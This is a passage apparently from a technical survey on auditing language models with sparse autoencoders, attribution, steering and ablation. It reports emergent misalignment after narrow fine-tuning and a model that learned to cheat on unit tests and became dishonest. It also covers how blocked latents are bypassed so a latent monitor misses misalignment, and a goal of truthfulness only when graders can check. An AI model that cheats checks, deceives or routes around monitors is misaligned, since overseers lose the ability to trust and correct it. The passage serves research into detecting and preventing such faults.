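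A model can also give bad answers without much change in the toxic persona latent (latent 10). After fine-tuning on human-written data, including good code, GPT-4o gave some misaligned answers and many incoherent ones, but the latent's activation barely changed. Wang and colleagues think this is a different effect, in which the model becomes generally incoherent. They may well be right, but an auditor who monitored only this latent would have missed the effect.

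All these comparisons used prompts chosen to bring out known misbehaviour. To test whether an auditor could do without such prompts, the researchers ranked the latents again using 100 random examples from each training dataset. The four latents in the table ranked between 45th and 73rd, so an auditor who read the first 75 labels would have seen all four. Two of the other six fell outside the top 1,000. This is encouraging, but the auditor would still have had to recognise which labels were important, and steering can't help with that until the auditor has some behaviour to grade.

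### Reversing the change

Emergent misalignment is easy to undo. Training the insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code lowered its misalignment score to 0.1%, or a single ambiguous answer. A similar amount of correct health advice lowered it to 0.5%, even though the training that caused the misalignment had nothing to do with health.

The recovery was less complete than these scores suggest. Latent 10 became less active after training on the health advice but did not return to its original level. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of bad behaviour were still more common than in the original model after 180 training steps. After a quick fix, a model could therefore pass the test that had revealed its emergent misalignment even though some of the change remained. Wang and colleagues also caution that light fine-tuning may not correct other kinds of misalignment.

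### Latents that become less active

The first analysis considered only latents whose activity rose. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* applied the same method to the 1,000 latents whose activity fell most after training on bad advice. Several of these latents made the misaligned models behave well again when the researchers restored the latents' activity.

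The most effective latent, which OpenAI calls the "assistant persona" latent, was also the one whose activation had fallen furthest. Steering with it brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in all the misaligned models, whereas every other latent that restored good behaviour also made the answers less coherent. In web text, it activates on instructional and explanatory writing. In chats, it is most active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn, where it is more active than any other latent. Increasing it makes answers clear, neutral and practical, and reducing it makes them whimsical.

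Restoring many of these latents suppressed misalignment, but removing them from the original GPT-4o did little to cause it. By contrast, strengthening the toxic persona latent caused misalignment in the original model, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. OpenAI concludes that toxic personas drive the bad behaviour while the assistant's usual persona protects against it.

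An auditor should therefore examine falls in feature activation as well as rises, and shouldn't expect the important features to have sinister labels, since one like "explanatory content" would be easy to skip. However, a fall in the assistant persona is a less specific sign of misalignment than a rise in the toxic one. OpenAI speculates that training a model to adopt any new persona suppresses the default, in which case training a model to write like a pirate might produce the same fall.

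### The replication on open-weight models

Vetter and colleagues repeated the work on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and compared it with a copy trained on good advice in the same subject. For each model, they took the 200 latents that rose most and the 200 that fell most, then selected about 30 in total by reading the labels. Latents for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play typically rose, while those for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity typically fell.

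| Model | Latents selected | Latents that caused misalignment | Highest misalignment from steering | Highest misalignment from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16.3% | 26.7% |

(The fine-tuning figures come from the paper's full results. Its summary gives lower ones for Llama and Qwen, which would put steering slightly ahead of fine-tuning in Llama.)

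These rates aren't comparable with those for GPT-4o, because the test used eight questions and a different grader. But they confirm the main finding that single latents can make several kinds of model broadly misaligned. As a control, Vetter and colleagues steered three of the models with 50 random latents each, drawn from the same 200 that had changed most. On average, the random latents caused misalignment in at most 0.2% of answers, compared with 2–5% for the selected ones. So the labels helped identify latents that cause misalignment, although about four in five of the selected latents had no such effect.

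The results differ from OpenAI's in a few ways. The most effective latent in Gemma 3 closely resembles the toxic persona, but other models had no single dominant villainous persona. Gemma 2's three strongest latents produced megalomania, rigid views on gender and calls for mass mobilisation. How much a latent rose did not predict its effect at all, and how well it caused misalignment did not predict how well it suppressed misalignment. The strongest latents in Qwen and Gemma 2 failed to restore good behaviour across the three subjects, but other latents did better. Subtracting Gemma 2's latent for megalomania brought misalignment close to 1% in all three subjects, and restoring latents that had fallen was similarly effective. In Llama, a latent for the assistant's claims about its role cut misalignment after medical training from 22.9% to 1.7%.

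An earlier, informal replication on Llama and Qwen found many of the same latents, but the activation of misalignment-related latents also rose after training on good medical advice, though by less. If any fine-tuning slightly raises their activation, an auditor who compares a model only with its original version will see signs of misalignment in harmless models. The replication also found that autoencoders trained on web text yielded fewer relevant latents than ones trained on chats, although OpenAI had used only pre-training text to train its own.

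### Whether the persona existed before training

The toxic persona latent came from an autoencoder trained on GPT-4o's base model, so its direction existed before the model was fine-tuned on bad advice. But the researchers still needed misaligned models to pick it out from two million others. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts a set of persona directions before any misaligned model exists, then tests them against random directions. This is better evidence that the persona helps cause the misalignment and isn't just a convenient description of it afterwards.

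Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for the origin of these latents. The texts that activated them most included fiction about villains, accounts of coercive relationships and sarcastic opinion pieces. Fine-tuning on these documents did not produce coherent misalignment, even after the researchers reformatted them as answers to prompts. The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini write new question-and-answer pairs inspired by the same documents. Training on those pairs raised misalignment to about 10%, with few incoherent answers. Pairs inspired by random documents had a weaker effect.

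It is unclear whether the question-and-answer format or the machine-written style caused the difference. Either way, a developer couldn't predict emergent misalignment just by checking training data for villains. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may instead attach an existing character to the assistant's role.

### Crosscoders

An autoencoder trained only on the original model can miss features that training created. A crosscoder avoids this by learning from both models at once. Each latent has one strength $z_i$ on a given token and a direction in each model:

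$$\hat h^{A} = b^{A} + \sum_i z_i v_i^{A}, \qquad \hat h^{B} = b^{B} + \sum_i z_i v_i^{B}.$$

$A$ is the model before training and $B$ is the model after it. The encoder takes activations from both models, and the loss adds their reconstruction errors. If the decoder vectors $v_i^A$ and $v_i^B$ are about equally long, the models share latent $i$. If $v_i^A$ is close to zero, the latent seems to be new, and an auditor can start with the new latents.

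With the L1 penalty, however, many latents that look new are not. The penalty on each latent is

$$\lambda z_i \big(\lVert v_i^{A} \rVert + \lVert v_i^{B} \rVert\big),$$

which can mislead an auditor in two ways.

One crosscoder error is called complete shrinkage. The L1 penalty lowers each latent's contribution by $\lambda/2$, as in an ordinary autoencoder, but it does so separately in each model. Suppose $\lambda = 0.4$ and a concept has size 0.15 in the original model and 1 in the fine-tuned one. The crosscoder represents it with size zero in the original model and 0.8 in the fine-tuned one, so the concept appears to be new although training only made it stronger. This error is especially misleading for an auditor who wants to know whether training created a persona or amplified one.

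The other error is latent decoupling. When both models represent a concept equally, the crosscoder can use either one shared latent or two model-specific latents that activate on the same text. The sparsity penalty is the same either way, because the lengths of the decoder vectors add up to the same total. With two latents, it wrongly looks as if training removed one feature and added another.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) measured both problems by comparing a base model with its chat version. An L1 crosscoder marked 3,176 latents as specific to the chat model, but most of them failed a check for these problems. A BatchTopK crosscoder largely avoided both, because it has no penalty on strength that would discourage keeping a faint copy of a concept, and because splitting a shared concept in two uses up an additional latent.

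Even a good crosscoder might not have worked better for GPT-4o. A persona that existed before training and became stronger should appear as a latent shared by both models, so an auditor who read only the new latents could miss it. Crosscoders seem more useful after long training, when new features are more likely and an autoencoder trained on the original model may no longer fit.

### What the comparison needs

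Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was fairly easy because they already knew about the misbehaviour, had prompts that produced it, and could grade it automatically. Methods that select latents by attribution or block them during training may change how researchers use a comparison, but researchers still need to know what to look for.

GPT-4o was also a clean reference, because it scored 0% before fine-tuning. If the original model already has the flaw, both models will show the same latents and the difference will be close to zero. An auditor of a finished commercial model might have to use the base model as the reference, and that comparison would include every change the developer made afterwards.

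The training also has to be narrow enough for the flaw to stand out. Even in the replication, with only 5,400 examples per subject, between 7% and 27% of latents changed at least slightly, or roughly 9,000 to 35,000 in an autoencoder with 131,000 latents. Most of the 200 that changed most were unrelated to alignment and concerned things such as the structure of a conversation. Full post-training teaches a model to follow instructions, use tools, refuse requests and reason at length, and latents for all of these would also appear among those that changed most. Comparing successive checkpoints would make each change smaller, but the auditor would have many more lists of latents to read.

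### Evidence about goal misgeneralisation

Emergent misalignment resembles goal misgeneralisation in that the training data fits more than one lesson. Bad car advice fits both "give bad advice about cars" and "be a malicious character", just as the CoinRun agent's training fitted both reaching the coin and going right. The model then behaves in new situations as though it had learned the broader lesson. The persona latents show that a sparse autoencoder can sometimes reveal which lesson the model learned, and the results on mixed data suggest that it can do so before an ordinary test does.

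But the resemblance is weaker for detection. In goal misgeneralisation, every training example can be correct, leaving no bad advice to find in the data and no obvious good-advice model to use as a reference. For CoinRun, the equivalent reference would be an agent trained with coins in random places, and a designer who thought of training that agent would already have suspected the problem. Comparing the trained agent with the untrained one wouldn't help much, since features for coins, walls and moving right could all become stronger whichever goal the agent had learned.

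Emergent misalignment also draws on a character type that language models learn well, because web text is full of villains. An autoencoder trained on that text is therefore likely to learn a latent for villains, which a grader can recognise without knowing how the model was trained. Gopher's needless questions didn't correspond to a familiar character type. A latent for "ask at least one question" might exist, but it wouldn't look dangerous to an auditor, and most of the answers it influenced would look fine.

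The model that learned to cheat on unit tests is probably the closest of these cases to goal misgeneralisation, because its narrow training made it dishonest in other situations without making it sound like a villain. The comparison found relevant latents in this model, but only after the researchers had chosen tests for deception and sabotage.

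## Testing whether a feature causes the behaviour

Finding the latents that produce misalignment requires a causal test, such as steering. In OpenAI's misaligned versions of GPT-4o, the latents whose activation increased most were not the ones that most effectively produced misalignment when steered.

### Why the largest change need not matter

A large change in a latent's activation may barely affect the output, and a small change may affect it a lot, depending on how sensitive later layers are to that latent. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives an example from Gemma 2 9B. After "In Turkey, people commonly speak", the model gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Ablating the latent that ranked first in a statistical analysis of activations barely changed this. Ablating the latent that ranked 23rd raised the probability to 0.403,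 although it changed the activations only a quarter as much. The researchers picked this example after seeing their results, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

They also prove that activations on ordinary prompts do not, in general, determine what an intervention will do. Suppose two numbers inside a model, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are always equal, and the output depends only on $x_2$. Then $x_1$ predicts the output perfectly, but changing $x_1$ alone has no effect. Similarly, two latents that are always active on the same text could both predict a behaviour even if only one of them affects it.

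*MoRFI* (2026) reports a similar problem when comparing two fine-tuned models. Ranking latents by their difference in average activation produced only 18–41% overlap with the paper's own selection. Most of the top latents that appeared only in the simpler ranking did not improve accuracy when the researchers steered with them.

Steering with every latent would take too much computing time, so researchers use attribution as a cheaper estimate of a latent's effect.

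### Deriving attribution

The version in Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, starts from a prompt and the model's bad completion. Let $L$ be the completion's log-loss, which is higher when the completion is less likely. Let $h$ be the activation at one token of the prompt, $\bar h$ the average activation over many prompts, and $v$ the latent's direction, with length 1.

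Mean ablation sets the component of $h$ along $v$ to its average value:

$$h' = h - \big((h - \bar h)\cdot v\big)\,v.$$

If this raises the loss, the component was making the completion more likely. Measuring the effect exactly takes a separate run of the model for each latent, and OpenAI's autoencoders typically have about two million. A first-order Taylor expansion replaces these runs with a straight-line estimate. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $h$, then

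$$L(h') \approx L(h) + g\cdot(h' - h).$$

Substituting the expression for $h'$ gives the attribution:

$$\Delta L \approx -(g\cdot v)\big((h - \bar h)\cdot v\big).$$

One backward pass through the model provides $g$ for every token of the prompt. Each latent then needs only a little arithmetic.

Suppose $g\cdot v = -0.2$, so the loss initially falls by 0.2 per unit moved along $v$. Suppose also that the activation's projection on $v$ is 3 above average. The attribution is then $-(-0.2)\times 3 = 0.6$, which means that removing the excess would raise the loss by about 0.6 and make the completion less likely. If $L$ is the total loss over the whole completion, the completion's probability would fall to about 55% of its previous value, since $e^{-0.6}\approx 0.55$.

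The attribution is zero if the projection equals its average, however steep the gradient. Ranking by the gradient alone would favour latents that could have promoted the completion, whether or not they were active. Dupre la Tour and Mossing therefore recommend using completions the model itself produced.

They average the attribution over the prompt's tokens, then subtract the attribution for a good completion of the same prompt. The prompt's activations are the same in both cases, so only the gradients differ. If the good completion has $g\cdot v = -0.15$, its attribution is 0.45 and the difference is 0.15. If a latent makes any fluent answer more likely, its attribution mostly cancels out. But the calculation uses only the prompt's tokens, so it misses a latent that first becomes active partway through the answer.

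### When the approximation fails

The attribution estimate is accurate only if the gradient stays roughly constant between the actual projection and the average one. Suppose the loss depends on the projection $x$ as $1 - \sigma(x)$, where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function, and that $x$ is 6 with an average of 0. The curve is almost flat at 6, so the attribution is only about 0.015, but moving $x$ to 0 would raise the loss by about 0.5. Attribution can therefore miss a latent that is so active that small changes in it barely affect the loss. Integrated gradients, which average the gradient along the path between the two values, can reduce this error.

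Guo and colleagues used gradients to estimate how changing a latent would affect the model's answer, testing GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. In 91–97% of the single-latent ablations that had any effect, the estimate correctly predicted whether the answer would become more or less likely. A linear probe was right in only 17–35% of cases, partly because it read only the last token and so often predicted no change. When they steered with a latent at its maximum observed activation, the effect was also nearly always in the direction the gradient predicted. At five times that activation, the error was usually more than half the size of the estimate. The tasks were simple and had short answers, such as naming capitals or completing antonyms, so the estimates may be less reliable for long misaligned replies.

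### OpenAI's two case studies

Dupre la Tour and Mossing first studied a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health information. They collected 35 pairs of completions, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer to the same prompt, and took the 100 latents with the largest difference in attribution between the two answers. Many had directions close to the output vectors of words such as "outrage", "fraudulent" and "hacker".

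For comparison, they took the 100 latents whose activity differed most between the misaligned model and an aligned one. They steered both models with the latents in each list and had GPT-5 grade the answers. The attribution list contained more latents that could reduce misalignment in the misaligned model or produce it in the aligned one, and its latents had a larger effect on average.

In the other case, a model sometimes validated a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. With 148 pairs of appropriate and undesirable answers, attribution again found more latents that could change the behaviour, and their average effect was again larger.

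In both cases, this is good evidence that attribution is a better way to choose latents for steering. Choosing them this way also requires only one model, which would help an auditor who has no clean earlier version. But the auditor still has to recognise bad answers and collect enough of them to compare.

The same latent ranked first by attribution in both cases and had the strongest steering effect. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. These figures are probably percentage points, at least for misalignment, because the aligned model showed no misaligned behaviour before steering. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call this latent "provocative" because steering with it produced aggressive and incendiary text. The web text that activated it most would, on its own, have suggested that it represented long political arguments.

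One latent may therefore contribute to two different faults, which the researchers found surprising. However, tone could also explain the result. The loss covers every word of a completion, so attribution picks up differences in tone as well as substance. If bad answers are generally more dramatic than good ones, a latent for dramatic language will rank highly for both faults. An auditor who found this latent would have reason to look more closely at the model, but couldn't tell from the latent which fault the model had.

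### Three different causal claims

Steering, ablation and attribution all provide causal evidence, but they answer different questions:

| Method | Positive result | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Adding the latent's direction produces the behaviour. | The latent can produce the behaviour. |
| Ablation | Removing the latent's contribution reduces the behaviour. | The behaviour depends on the latent in the cases tested. |
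| Attribution | The estimated change in loss is large. | The latent probably contributed to this particular completion. |

Suppose a model gives bad medical advice because it has learned false facts. Steering it with a latent for villains might make the advice even worse. But ablating that latent would leave the false facts in place, and its attribution for the original answers could be close to zero. Steering alone would therefore wrongly suggest that the latent caused the original answers.

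A researcher would need to ablate an unintended cue to find out whether a model relies on it, because steering could show only that the cue can affect the output.

### How strong steering can mislead

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, varied the strength of a latent labelled "AI self-disclaimer" in Qwen3-1.7B. Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained a disclaimer. At a strength of +500, about a third of the typical length of an activation, the model adopted the voice of a contemplative philosopher, although only a minority of its answers were fully coherent. At +1,000, the disclaimers disappeared, the opposite of what the label suggests. A researcher who tested only one strength could have misunderstood what the latent does.

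Researchers often use strong steering because its effects are easier to judge. For this reason, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, steered Gemma 3 4B at twice each latent's peak activation. They found four latents that made the model stop playing a character and comment on the task as an assistant. Such strong steering might have garbled the instruction to play the character, so they steered again after the model had already replied in character. Three of the four latents still had the effect.

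Steering can also restore good behaviour without reversing what training did. In *MoRFI*, the most effective settings pushed latents well past their levels in the reference model. The resulting activations matched neither model, so the improvement doesn't show that those latents caused the original problem.

A useful control is to steer with random directions that change the activations by the same amount as the feature does. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that random directions also harmed the text, reducing its variety of words by about a third. They therefore compared the kinds of damage caused by the feature and by the random directions.

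### Why ablation can miss a cause

Ablating a component may have little effect because other parts of the model make up for it. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that after researchers ablated one layer of attention heads in language models, a later layer appeared to take over its function. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) estimates the amount of compensation by subtraction. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct token, but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up about 0.3.

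An ablation can change a model's output by less than the ablated component contributed. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that later components were already opposing the ablated one, so the smaller change may not mean that a backup switched on. Suppose a neuron adds 5 to the score for "true", and a later component reacts to that neuron by subtracting 2. Ablating the neuron removes both effects, so the score falls by only 3, as it would if a backup had supplied the other 2.

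Ahmad and colleagues tested this in four models that judged whether statements were true. They gradually weakened and then reversed the signal in one or two central neurons. Of the 81 later components that the signal could reach, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the signal's strength, and 52 of those 68 opposed it. If this account holds more widely, a small effect from ablation is a fair measure of how much the output depends on a component overall, but a poor guide to what the component does directly. The tests covered neurons and other directions in the models' weights, not the latents of sparse autoencoders.

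The result of an ablation also depends on what replaces the component's original value. Setting the component to zero or to its average can remove different amounts of the relevant signal, and the amounts vary between prompts. An auditor who reports that "ablation had no effect" should say which kind of ablation they used.

Several latents may also contribute to the same function. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found three nearly independent directions in Qwen3-1.7B that they could suppress one at a time without disrupting ordinary tasks. When they suppressed all three at the same setting, some recipes and instructions for changing a tyre contained placeholders instead of content. This happened in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions that changed the activations by a similar amount. Testing single latents would have missed this joint effect. But the finding also shows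 that ablating many latents together may remove a bad behaviour only because the model can no longer do the task.

Ablating latents in several layers adds a complication, because much of the residual stream passes from one layer to the next. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, found that the effect of replacing activations with reconstructions at several layers was not the sum of the effects at each layer. An auditor therefore can't test each layer separately and add up the results.

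### Shared directions

If two latents have overlapping directions, attribution can assign one latent's effect to the other. Suppose $v_1 \cdot v_2 = 0.6$, only the first latent is active, and the activation is 3 above average along $v_1$. Its projection on $v_2$ is then 1.8 above average. If the gradient is $-0.2\,v_1$, the first latent's attribution is 0.6, and the second's is $0.12 \times 1.8 \approx 0.22$ even though it is inactive. This error arises because OpenAI's formula uses the projection on a latent's direction, regardless of whether the encoder made the latent active.

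Interventions can also join two directions that have nothing to do with each other. In Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), *Parasite Features*, the illustration is a model with one direction that records whether a sentence is about a man or a woman, but that no later layer uses, and another that determines whether the next verb is singular or plural. Write $x$ for the first and $y$ for the second, and suppose the verb is plural when $y$ is positive:

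1. "The man" gives $(x, y) = (-1, -0.5)$, and "the woman" gives $(1, -0.5)$. Both take a singular verb.
2. A researcher takes the diagonal direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and replaces the man's value along it with the woman's.
3. This adds $(1, 1)$ to the man's activation, which becomes $(0, 0.5)$, so the verb becomes plural.

The experiment seems to show that the model uses gender to choose the verb's number, but it doesn't. Sutter and colleagues found real cases of this error in tests of grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, while testing a method that searches for directions to swap between prompts rather than a sparse autoencoder. Sparse autoencoders are partly protected from this error because their training encourages each latent's direction to reconstruct what its encoder detects.

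### Blocking latents during training

If certain latents are necessary for misalignment, preventing them from changing during fine-tuning should prevent the misalignment. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B in *BLOCK-EM*. They compared the original model with a copy trained on bad financial advice and took the 250 latents that rose most and the 250 that fell most. They kept those that could cause misalignment in the original and reduce it in the copy, then chose the best 20 after limiting incoherent answers to 10%.

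They then fine-tuned the original model again with an extra penalty. For a latent that rises with misalignment, the penalty at each token of the training answers is

$$\lambda\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(z_i - z_i^{\text{original}}\big)^2,$$

where $z_i^{\text{original}}$ is the latent's strength in the original model on the same text. If that strength is 0.2 and training raises it to 0.5, the penalty is $0.09\lambda$. If training lowers it to 0.1, there is no penalty. Latents that fall with misalignment have the opposite penalty.

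Ordinary training on bad financial advice made 40% of the answers on separate test prompts misaligned. A moderate penalty on 20 latents reduced this to 21%, and a very strong one reduced it to 2.8%, though 12% of the answers were then incoherent. Across six subjects, an intermediate penalty cut misalignment by an average of 93%, while incoherence rose by 2.7 percentage points. The models still learned to give the bad advice in their training data almost as often as they did without the penalty. The same 20 latents worked in every subject, although they came only from the model trained on financial advice.

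Penalising 20 random latents did not help, and penalising the 20 that changed most helped only partly. This is strong evidence that the steering tests had identified latents involved in how the misalignment develops, and further evidence that a large change in a latent is not enough to conclude that it is involved.

However, misalignment returned when training continued. After two passes through the financial data with a fairly strong penalty, about 32% of answers were misaligned. The penalty itself stayed close to zero, so the blocked latents had not simply become active again on the training text. Ustaomeroglu and Qu looked for the new route in three ways:

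- They froze every layer after layer 20, where they had applied the penalty. Misalignment still returned, so it didn't require changes in those later layers.
- They replaced the model's layer-20 activation with the original model's at each token it wrote. Misalignment fell to 0%, which suggests that the harmful signal was already present at that layer.
- They searched layer 20 again and found new latents that could affect misalignment, with about 60% of the steering effect of the first set. Blocking both sets kept misalignment lower, but did not eliminate it.

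The most likely explanation is that the model learned to use other directions in the same layer during training. The researchers consider it less likely that the old latents had changed their meaning, because the autoencoder still reconstructed the activations well. This is fairly weak evidence, since good reconstruction doesn't show that later layers use a latent in the same way as before.

The 20 latents were therefore the easiest route to misalignment, but not the only one. If the blocked latents activate as little on other prompts as they did on the training text, a monitor that reads only those latents could miss a model that gives misaligned answers a third of the time. A developer who trains against a set of latents should not rely on those latents to check the result.

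### Attribution graphs

Attribution as described so far estimates how much each latent affects the output. An attribution graph also estimates how latents affect one another. Its nodes are latents at particular layers and tokens, and each edge is the estimated contribution of one latent to a later one. Researchers usually build these graphs with transcoders.

This could help detect a goal that has no latent of its own. The honest and biased shopping assistants described earlier could have the same active latents, while only the biased assistant's graph has an edge from "Acme" to "recommend this product".

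The graph still leaves out whatever the autoencoders fail to reconstruct. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) makes this explicit when it traces how steering affects an output. If $F$ is the output, $s$ the strength of steering and $e_t$ the reconstruction error at token $t$, then for a single layer

$$\frac{dF}{ds} = \sum_{t,i}\frac{\partial F}{\partial z_{t,i}}\frac{dz_{t,i}}{ds} + \sum_t \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_t}\cdot\frac{de_t}{ds}.$$

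The first sum covers the latents and the second covers the errors. A graph can include the errors as nodes, but nobody can say what those nodes represent, so if the errors carry 30% of the effect, that 30% is unexplained. Many graphs also take as given which earlier tokens the attention heads read from, so they don't show why the heads read from one part of the prompt and not another.

A graph also usually describes a single prompt. A graph that links "Acme" to a recommended kettle would explain that recommendation, but it wouldn't show whether the assistant also favours Acme's toasters.

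## Telling apart two goals that agree in training

Ablation could help with the problem that makes goal misgeneralisation hard to detect, because it might show which of two cues a model relies on when both give the same answers in training. Suppose a classifier reads short biographies and decides whether each person is a nurse or a professor. In the training data, every nurse is a woman and every professor is a man. The intended cue is a description of nursing work, and the unintended cue is language about a woman. A classifier that uses either cue gets every training example right. Its mistakes appear only on biographies that separate the two:

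| Biography | In the training data? | Answer if the classifier uses occupation | Answer if it uses gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse (both cues) | Yes | Nurse | Nurse |
| Male nurse (intended cue only) | No | Nurse | Professor |
| Female professor (unintended cue only) | No | Professor | Nurse |
| Male professor (neither cue) | Yes | Professor | Professor |

In reinforcement learning, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls cases like the two middle rows "distinguishing" levels. In its experiments, agents from nearly every combination of training method and training data scored highly on non-distinguishing levels, including agents that pursued the wrong goal on distinguishing levels.

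### What ablation should show

An auditor who has no male nurses or female professors to test could try to create the missing cases inside the model. If the auditor takes the biography of a female nurse and ablates the latents for women, later layers should receive roughly what they would receive from a biography that didn't mention gender. What happens to the answer "nurse" depends on the rule that the classifier has learned:

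| Rule | Ablate the latents for nursing | Ablate the latents for women |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation only | Answer changes | No change |
| Gender only | No change | Answer changes |
| Either cue is enough | No change | No change |
| Both cues are necessary | Answer changes | Answer changes |

(On a male professor, both cues are already absent, so neither ablation should matter.)

If the classifier follows the "either cue" rule, ablating the latents for just one cue has no effect, so a researcher who tests each cue separately could wrongly conclude that the classifier uses neither. Ablating both sets of latents together would show that it does rely on them.

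Mixtures of the two cues are harder to spot. Let $c_o$ and $c_g$ be 1 when the occupation and gender cues are present and 0 otherwise, and suppose the classifier answers "nurse" when

$$s = w_o c_o + w_g c_g > 0.5.$$

The weights $(w_o, w_g) = (1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.4, 0.6)$ all give a score of 1 to a female nurse and 0 to a male professor. With the mixed weights, ablating gender lowers the nurse's score to 0.4 and changes the answer, while ablating occupation lowers it to 0.6 and doesn't. Judging by answers alone, the auditor would conclude that the classifier used only gender. The drops in score are more informative because they equal the weights, 0.6 for gender and 0.4 for occupation.

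All of this assumes that each cue has its own latents and that no copy of it survives in the reconstruction error.

### Sparse feature circuits and SHIFT

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, ran much the same experiment on real biographies. A sparse feature circuit is a kind of attribution graph whose nodes are the latents and reconstruction errors of sparse autoencoders. The researchers trained autoencoders throughout Pythia-70M, a 70-million-parameter language model, and then trained a linear classifier on the model's activations for biographies of male professors and female nurses only.

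The test set had equal numbers of people from all four groups, so a classifier that used only gender would match their gender 100% of the time and their profession 50% of the time. The trained classifier matched gender 87.4% of the time and profession 61.9%, so it relied mostly, but not entirely, on the unintended cue, gender.

Their remedy, which they call SHIFT (Spurious Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), has four steps:

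1. Use attribution to find the latents that contribute most to the classifier's correct answers on the training data. In Pythia there were 67.
2. Have a person look at the text that activates each latent and the tokens it promotes, and judge whether it is relevant to the task. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant, mostly because they concerned gender.
3. Set the irrelevant latents to zero.
4. If necessary, train the classifier again on the same data.

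The last step works without any male nurses because, once the gender latents are gone, the classifier has to learn about occupation from the same examples. Marks and colleagues later repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 2B. The table gives accuracy at identifying professions in the balanced set, along with accuracy for whichever of the four groups did worst:

| Classifier | Pythia-70M, overall | Pythia-70M, worst group | Gemma 2 2B, overall | Gemma 2 2B, worst group |
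|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 24.4% | 67.7% | 18.2% |
| After SHIFT, without retraining | 88.5% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| After SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 89.0% | 95.0% | 92.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% | 95.0% | 93.1% |

With retraining, SHIFT nearly matched a classifier that had learned from all four groups. Ablating the same number of random latents had almost no effect. Neurons were a poor substitute, because the researchers could hardly interpret any of them. Even when they used the balanced set to pick out the neurons most responsible for the gender bias, ablating those neurons worked much less well, since they also helped to identify professions. (Both models are far smaller than the one on which Cammarata bases his claim that most neurons are readable.)

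Concept bottleneck probing, which doesn't use sparse autoencoders, came fairly close, reaching 83.3% on Pythia and 90.2% on Gemma. It classifies each biography by how strongly the model associates it with a list of named concepts. But someone has to write that list, whereas a person applying SHIFT can notice gender among latents that nobody chose in advance.

### Whether the test was too easy

The critique *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* argues that the experiment provides little evidence about harder problems. Gender shows up in the dataset's biographies mainly as words such as "she" and "Mrs". Ablating just ten latents immediately after the model's first step, which turns each token into a vector, raised Pythia's accuracy to 85.6%, close to the 88.5% from ablating all 55. An auditor who could list the offending words would not need an autoencoder, because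 deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the training text and then training a classifier on an early layer gave 93.7% accuracy overall and 89.2% for the worst group.

The critique is about a flaw in the dataset and doesn't conclude that SHIFT is a bad method. But it leaves much less reason to expect the result to carry over to an unintended cue that no list of words can capture.

Marks's post on the wider problem, *Discriminating behaviorally identical classifiers*, drew a different objection. The researchers interpreted the latents using a large public collection of text, which surely contains male nurses and female professors. The labels may therefore have relied on information from the very cases that the training data lacked. Marks replies that the training biographies alone would have worked about as well, because a latent active only on female pronouns is easy to recognise in any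 text. He concedes that the biographies could not have ruled out a latent for "female pronouns, but only when they refer to a nurse", though he considers that hypothesis a bit crazy.

He is surely right about pronouns, but with goals, conditions of this kind are often the whole concern. It is reasonable to hypothesise that a model trained with ratings has the goal "tell the truth, but only when a grader could check". Training examples that graders could check would never distinguish this goal from "tell the truth".

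Later work has mostly made SHIFT easier to score. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, automates it by training a probe on the unintended cue and ablating the latents that contribute most to that probe. The score is the share of the lost accuracy that ablation recovers:

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{ablated}} - A_{\text{original}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{original}}}.$$

Here the oracle is a classifier that never had the bias. By this formula, SHIFT without retraining would score $(88.5 - 61.9)/(93.0 - 61.9) \approx 0.86$ on Pythia. The automated version makes it easier to compare autoencoders, but training the probe requires labels for the unintended cue. The score measures how well an autoencoder separates two known concepts, not whether a person would notice an unknown one.

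Some evidence comes from a larger model, Gemma 2 9B. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) ablated latents to remove stereotypes while keeping the model's ability to recognise demographic groups. Choosing latents by attribution reduced racial and gender stereotypes about professions without harming the recognition of names. For stereotypes about education, choosing them by correlation worked better. Both biases were known beforehand, but an auditor facing an unknown one wouldn't know which method to trust.

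### Removing a cue during training

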